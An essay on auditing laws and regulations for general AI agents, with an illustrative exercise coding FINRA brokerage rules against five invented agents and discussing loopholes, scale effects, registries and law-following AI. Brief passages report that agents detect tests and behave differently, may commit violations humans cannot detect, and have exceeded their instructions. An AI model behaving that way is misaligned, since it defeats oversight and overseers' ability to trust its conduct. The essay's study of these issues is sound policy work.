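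The institutional category would also cover problems that fall between regulators, such as the missing driving test for software. Most of the coding schemes don't cover these problems, although the White House categories come close because they include whether an agency has the power to adjust a rule. Crootof and Ard add that laws can overlap and conflict, citing a John Deere tractor full of software that may fall under ten or more federal agencies. An auditor who reads only one agency's rules will not find those conflicts.

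The labels an audit uses can influence the remedy. Crootof and Ard discuss a houseboat in a world that has one set of laws for houses and another for boats. A lawyer can say that both sets apply, which favours clarifying them, or that neither anticipated the houseboat, which favours a new law. The IMO compiled a list of "common gaps" and wrote a new code, while American agencies asked about "barriers" and often granted relief from them. Their different legal powers explain much of this contrast, but an auditor who records only barriers will probably recommend removing them.

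## How an audit of rules for general AI agents would run

The Volpe reviewers knew that the machine in each of their operating concepts would be moving a truck, but an auditor of AI agents can't be as sure what an agent will do. An agent that summarises documents for a brokerage firm in the morning could be answering customers by the afternoon, with only new instructions and a password to another system. Different rules would then apply, even if everyone at the firm still thought of it as the same machine.

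An agent also has no obvious location, whereas a truck is always in some state and subject to that state's traffic law. Kolt and colleagues list several places that could determine whose law an agent should follow, including where it operates, where its servers are, where its developer or user is based, and where the people it affects live. For a single purchase, these could be in five different countries.

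Several companies may contribute to one agent. In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) describe a firm that takes another company's published language model, adds software that lets the model act repeatedly towards a goal, and connects it to a live database. The EU's AI Act gives separate duties to the "provider", who develops a system, and the "deployer", who uses it. This firm looks like a deployer, but it has decided most of what the agent can do. The Act can treat a company as the provider of a high-risk system if it substantially modifies that system, so the roles are less rigid than Osmond and Jego suggest. An auditor still has to find out which company made which part.

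Firms can run thousands of copies of an agent cheaply, and the copies may deal with other companies' agents. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) distinguishes agents that someone built to break the law from unlawful results that emerge when harmless agents interact, such as pricing programs that end up colluding. Auditors who examine one agent at a time will miss the results that emerge from interaction.

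### Rules that depend on effort

Kolt and colleagues' warning about machine speed and scale applies especially to agents. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt imagines billions of agents making rapid small decisions that are "individually benign but collectively destructive". A rule that carries over word for word can therefore still fail to prevent harm when agents act at that scale.

Bots that resell restaurant reservations are a simple example. Free booking works because a person has to make each reservation and can eat only one dinner at a time. The bots follow the same procedure, but they remove the effort that kept free booking usable.

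*Law at the Speed of AI* cites a much more serious case, the Australian welfare scheme known as Robodebt, as documented harm from automated decisions at scale. Officials had long compared the income that welfare recipients reported with tax records. Staff investigated when the figures differed, which limited them to about 20,000 cases a year. From 2016, software sent up to 20,000 letters a week, and recipients had to show that they did not owe the money. The scheme averaged a year's income over fortnights, which was unlawful, and the error reached hundreds of thousands of people because nobody had to open each file. Robodebt is an imperfect illustration, because this method would have been wrong even in a single case and the scheme used ordinary software, not AI agents.

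Machines can also obey or enforce a rule too strictly. Kolt and colleagues point out that lawmakers expect only partial enforcement, and that a self-driving car that never exceeds the speed limit would obey it even in a medical emergency. Similarly, a fine that deters speeding when police catch one speeding driver in a hundred is harsh if software catches all of them.

Kolt himself raises the main counterargument, that law has dealt for centuries with companies and governments, whose abilities also exceed any individual's. He calls law's record "mixed". Companies are also a weaker precedent than they seem, because until recently they had to hire more staff to do more, which takes time and money. An auditor should therefore treat effort as an assumption about people, like sleep or eyesight, and ask what would happen to each procedure if somebody used it a million times a day.

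### Seven steps

The earlier audits suggest the following procedure:

1. **Choose the rules.** Start from a job, not from one agency's rulebook. The missing driving test for software was in state law, which the reviewers of the federal car standards did not read.
2. **Describe the operating concepts.** For each one, record what the agent may do, which systems it can reach, how many copies run and how fast, who supplies each part, and who can stop it.
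3. **List the human assumptions.** Include effort, and the fact that a person is in one place at a time. Read the history of a rule as well as its text.
4. **Code every provision against every concept.** Two readers should do this separately and keep both sets of codes, so that their disagreements stay visible.
5. **Ask the loophole question.** Work from the job, not the text, and consult the people who do it and the people they serve, who will know things that the auditor doesn't.
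6. **Choose a remedy.** Name the body that has the power to adopt it, and check whether it removes a protection elsewhere.
7. **Test the result.** Run agents in a simulated workplace under the old wording and the new, read a sample of the provisions that nobody flagged, and repeat the exercise when the agents change.

The last step is easier for agents than for ships, because a simulated office costs much less than a sea trial. Kolt and colleagues suggest that AI systems could look for loopholes in existing law and help to close them, much as security testers attack a network to find its weak points. But Kolt notes that agents often detect that they are being tested and act differently, so good behaviour in a simulated office is only weak evidence that they would behave well in a real one.

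### What counts as an agent

Describing the operating concepts is hard because official bodies do not agree on what an agent is. Osmond and Jego compared eleven definitions from laws, policy documents and one academic paper, and found no widely adopted binding definition of "agentic AI". The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, reserves the term for a system that coordinates several agents. The G7 countries single out "the most advanced foundation models and generative AI systems" in their principles.

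Osmond and Jego object that neither definition identifies the systems that can do damage. One agent working alone can delete a database. An older model can do so if it has permission to change the database, but a very advanced model that only writes text cannot. They trace the faulty definitions to four recurring mistakes: describing software as if it thought like a person, confusing a model's power with its ability to act, treating autonomy as a scale, and misunderstanding how these systems learn and remember.

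Their objection to scales is only partly convincing. They see autonomy as structural, since an agent acts, observes the result and acts again, whereas a simple chatbot answers once. But their own proposed definition requires "minimal human intervention", which is a matter of degree. A firm that approves every step its agent takes runs a different risk from one that checks weekly, even if the software is identical.

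An agent's permissions matter more than its label. An auditor can describe each of an agent's functions separately, as the IMO's code does for ships, and then the definition a legislature eventually chooses matters much less.

### An exercise with six brokerage rules

The exercise below applies the procedure to rules from FINRA, the private body that regulates US brokerage firms under the Securities and Exchange Commission's oversight. The rules are real, but the agents are invented, and the codes are illustrations that don't represent FINRA's views.

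Most of the quotations below come from FINRA's *1210. Registration Requirements*. The wording on supervision comes from the summary in *GenAI*, the generative AI section of FINRA's 2026 oversight report. A "principal" is a senior employee who has qualified to supervise others.

| Rule | What it requires | What it assumes about people |
|---|---|---|
| Registration (1210) | "Each person engaged in" a firm's securities business registers, normally after passing exams | Whoever passes the exam then does the job |
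| Two principals (1210.01) | Most firms have "at least two officers or partners" registered as principals | Two people can disagree |
| Continuing education (1210.07, 1240) | "All registered persons" complete regular training | People forget, and rules change |
| Supervision (3110) | A "reasonably designed supervisory system tailored to its business" | Staff work at a pace that a supervisor can follow |
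| Suitability (2111) | A "reasonable basis to believe" that a recommendation suits the customer | Whoever recommends an investment has beliefs about it |
| Communications (2210) | A principal approves many messages to the public before they go out | People write slowly enough for someone to read it all |

A federal regulation with a similar test has replaced the suitability rule for most individual customers, but the older rule is simpler to use here.

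The five operating concepts are:

- **A. Drafting agent.** It writes messages that a registered employee reads before sending.
- **B. Chat agent.** It talks to customers and recommends investments, and a principal reads a sample of the conversations.
- **C. Trading agent.** It chooses and places trades in customers' accounts within set limits, and a person can stop it.
- **D. Supervising agent.** It replaces one of the firm's two principals, approving messages and reviewing colleagues' work.
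- **E. Customer's own agent.** A software company supplies it to the customer. It picks her investments and places orders through the firm's website.

The chat and trading agents resemble types that brokerage firms are already exploring, according to *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, an article by Ruppert, a senior FINRA official. In the table, "fine" means the rule works as written, or it doesn't apply and nobody loses anything. "Unclear" means the answer depends on how FINRA reads the rule.

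| Rule | A. Drafting | B. Chat | C. Trading | D. Supervising | E. Customer's own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Fine | Loophole | Unclear | Barrier | Fine |
| Two principals | Fine | Fine | Fine | Barrier | Fine |
| Continuing education | Fine | Loophole | Unclear | Barrier | Fine |
| Supervision | Fine | Unclear | Unclear | Barrier | Fine |
| Suitability | Fine | Unclear | Unclear | Fine | Loophole |
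| Communications | Fine | Unclear | Fine | Barrier | Unclear |

Of the 30 cells, 14 are fine, eight are unclear, five are barriers and three are loopholes.

All five barriers concern the supervising agent, which cannot be an officer or partner. The firm could avoid them by keeping two human principals and letting both use the agent as a tool. FINRA accepts that firms may use generative AI in supervision, and suggests that their procedures address the model's integrity, reliability and accuracy. But if both principals rely on the same agent, they will probably miss the same things, and the firm would lose much of the benefit of a second opinion.

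The chat agent creates a loophole in the registration rule. As with the trucking licence, software is not a "person", so nothing that talks to the customer has to have passed an exam. FINRA could respond by examining the agent, but the exam was designed for people. Applicants may not receive "assistance", and it is hard to say what that means for a program that looks things up as it works. FINRA keeps its questions confidential, but the model's training text may include some of them.

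Someone who fails the exam must wait 30 days before trying again, or 180 days after three consecutive failures within two years. A developer could get around the wait by submitting fifty slightly different versions of an agent on the same morning. A person who has been unregistered for two years generally must retake the exam, presumably because knowledge fades or goes out of date. Software doesn't forget in that way, but an update can change how it behaves overnight. A functionally equivalent rule would therefore require a new test for each version, with questions the developer has never seen and trial conversations with customers, since a program may pass a written exam and still handle a confused caller badly.

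The registration rule is unclear for the trading agent, but FINRA's *1220. Registration Categories* offers a useful precedent. It requires the people mainly responsible for designing certain algorithmic trading strategies to register as securities traders, which moves the exam from the person who trades to the person who designs the trading program. This works less well for a general agent, which may devise a strategy from one sentence of instructions. The designer could be the company that trained the model, the employee who wrote the sentence, or arguably nobody.

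The rule on communications is unclear for the chat agent because a chatbot's output may legally count as correspondence, a retail communication or an institutional one, depending on who receives it and how widely the firm distributes it (Plyler, 2025, *FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms Use of GenAI*). The agent could not hold a conversation if a principal had to approve every reply in advance, but treating every reply as private correspondence would let it give thousands of customers the same bad advice without anyone approving it first.

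The loophole for the customer's own agent is the hardest to see from FINRA's rulebook. The suitability rule binds brokerage firms and the people who work for them. It does not cover a software company that supplies an agent, and the brokerage firm has made no recommendation. Other laws may apply, particularly those on investment advisers, but an auditor who reads only FINRA's rules cannot tell whether those laws protect the customer.

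### The same exercise at higher volume

The drafting agent looks harmless in the table because an employee reads every message. Suppose it writes 2,000 a day. An employee who spends five minutes on each can read 96 in an eight-hour day. To approve all 2,000, she could spend only about 14 seconds on each, and would probably stop reading them.

The auditor should then change the drafting agent's supervision and communications cells from "fine" to "loophole", which leaves 12 cells fine and raises the number of loopholes to five. Neither the rules nor the software has changed. If the auditor had described the agent without saying how much it writes, they would have missed this problem.

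A daily limit on messages would fix the problem, but it would also remove most of the reason for buying the agent. The firm could instead have the employee check a random sample closely and let the rest go out unchecked. That is at least more honest than 2,000 meaningless approvals, but it makes the drafting agent more like the chat agent and leaves the same questions unanswered.

### What FINRA has told firms

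FINRA has not rewritten any of these rules for agents. It calls them technologically neutral and says they still apply when firms use AI. Its annual oversight report first discussed the risks of AI agents in its 9 December 2025 edition, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). The law firm Snell & Wilmer argues in *FINRA's 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI* that a firm's duties change materially once a system can act as well as write.

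FINRA lists the risk that general-purpose agents may lack the knowledge that specialised financial work requires. The registration exam addresses this risk for human employees before they start work. FINRA asks firms to consider the risk for agents but sets no equivalent test. Ruppert also acknowledges that agents may lack "the transparency and predictability that traditional supervisory and governance practices assume". This is a human assumption in the sense used here, and a regulator identified it without an audit.

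FINRA makes more specific suggestions in its newest report, published on 7 December 2026. According to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026), FINRA suggests that firms give agents narrow access to their systems, keep detailed logs, decide clearly who can shut an agent down, and keep agents away from trading and payment systems. The trading agent in the exercise would go against the last suggestion. These are suggested practices, not new rules, and firms may find them harder to keep to as use grows. A quarter of member firms now report using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier.

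### Registries and agent identity

When customers use their own agents, the brokerage firm needs a way to tell whose agent has logged in. Almazora reports a notable increase in thefts by criminals who take over customers' accounts with stolen passwords. The firm will let these thieves in if it admits anything with the right password, but blocking all software will also turn away customers' agents.

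*Law at the Speed of AI* argues that existing technical standards solve only part of this problem. They can establish that an agent exists and that somebody's system authorised it, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether that person had the right to authorise it. The paper proposes a registry of owners to fill this gap. Kolt and colleagues also support registering AI models and identifying particular systems, mainly so that researchers and officials can monitor how they behave.

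NIST, the US standards agency, proposed a project in February 2026 on applying existing digital identity standards to AI agents. Its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework does not define agents separately and relies heavily on testing and validation. Osmond and Jego consider these methods better suited to checking a single output than a long, unpredictable series of actions. Testing complete tasks would partly answer this objection, though it could never cover every path an agent might take.

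A registry would be most useful for finding whom a rule applies to. It would help least with agents that have no responsible person behind them, a problem that *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) leaves to legal scholars and lawmakers. Registration also doesn't show whether an agent is competent, and a thief could take over a registered agent as easily as an account. Officials would also have to decide what to register. Registering each copy would be impractical if copies exist for only a few minutes, but a single entry for each model would cover unrelated customers.

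### Agents that obey the law as if they were human

One shortcut is to leave the rules unchanged and build agents that refrain from anything that would be unlawful for a human. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues developed this idea in *Law-Following AI*. Kolt and colleagues, who include O'Keefe, give the example of an agent that makes no fraudulent claims when it advertises a product, whether or not the law on fraud applies to software. Under this approach, nobody has to settle whether the agent is a legal person, and the standard for agents changes when a legislature changes the law.

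The shortcut works well for simple prohibitions. None of the five brokerage agents should mislead customers or trade on inside information, and that is clear without an audit. The shortcut works poorly for rules about qualifications, because it doesn't specify which human to imagine. A person who isn't registered with FINRA may not recommend investments to a firm's customers, so a chat agent that behaved like a law-abiding unregistered person would refuse to give advice. If the developer told it to behave like a registered person, it would give advice without having shown the knowledge that registration requires.

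It would also preserve rules that serve no purpose for a machine, such as limits on driving hours.

The best-known objection is that many offences depend on what a person knew or meant, and lawyers disagree about whether software can know or mean anything. A person who tells a customer that a risky bond is guaranteed might have committed fraud or made an honest mistake, depending on what they knew or meant. It is unclear how to apply that distinction to a chat agent that says the same thing.

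One reply is to adapt the legal concepts. Kolt cites proposals to define intent for algorithms and to judge an AI's conduct against that of a "reasonable robot". Courts already infer what people intended from what they did, and they attribute intentions to companies, which have no minds. An agent's records may provide better evidence than a human witness if they accurately reflect how it reached its decision, but that is far from certain.

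A second reply is that developers don't need to establish intent, as a court does when it decides whether to punish someone for a false statement. A developer can train the agent not to call a bond guaranteed unless it has checked. This would rule out some honest mistakes that are legal for humans, but those are also worth preventing. The reply is persuasive for false statements, but less so for conduct that is lawful or unlawful only because of its purpose. For example, a trader may place a large order and cancel it a second later for good reasons, but doing so to deceive other traders is illegal. Training an agent never to cancel orders would prevent this deception, but the agent would be of little use for trading.

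It is also uncertain how reliably developers can make agents obey. Kolt reports that researchers have built tests for insider trading, misrepresentation and copyright violations, and that in some cases telling an agent to follow the relevant law improves its behaviour. But a very capable agent might avoid obvious violations and commit ones that humans can't easily detect. Kolt and colleagues describe legal compliance as a "lower bound" on safe behaviour. Compliance cannot replace the loophole question, because an agent can obey every rule and still not provide the protections that no rule requires.

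### Whether reasonable care is enough

Some lawyers would see no need for a full audit, because much of the law consists of open-ended standards. A duty to take reasonable care applies to whoever deploys an agent, and courts can decide what it requires as the technology changes. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, makes a related argument about criminal law, that it would be better to set general principles for liability when agents are involved than to amend the Computer Misuse Act, the Fraud Act and dozens of other statutes one by one.

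Standards also handle unpredictable agents better than one might expect. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that courts look at whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it happened. Agents have already exceeded their instructions in published incidents, so a company that deploys one without limits on its authority or a way to stop it will struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen the harm.

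This is a good reason not to rewrite every statute, but the brokerage exercise shows why an audit is still needed. The rules on supervision and suitability are open-ended, and they account for four of the eight unclear cells. A firm with a chat agent knows that its supervision must be "reasonably designed", but not whether that means reading one conversation in ten or one in a thousand. It may not find out until FINRA brings a case. The requirement for two officers or partners is specific, and a general duty of care would not allow an agent to count as either.

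Standards based on human conduct also give little guidance on volume. A reasonable person who books a table or sends an email takes no precautions against doing it a million times. Courts could develop a duty for agents to take such precautions, but only if somebody sues, and victims who each lose a few dollars rarely do.

An auditor with limited time could start with rules that specify a person, a number, a place or an exam, and leave open-ended standards until last. *From Turing to Tomorrow* accepts that some sectors may need their own responses. Brokerage is probably one of them, because its exams and approvals are meant to protect customers before they lose money, whereas a duty of reasonable care mostly helps them afterwards.
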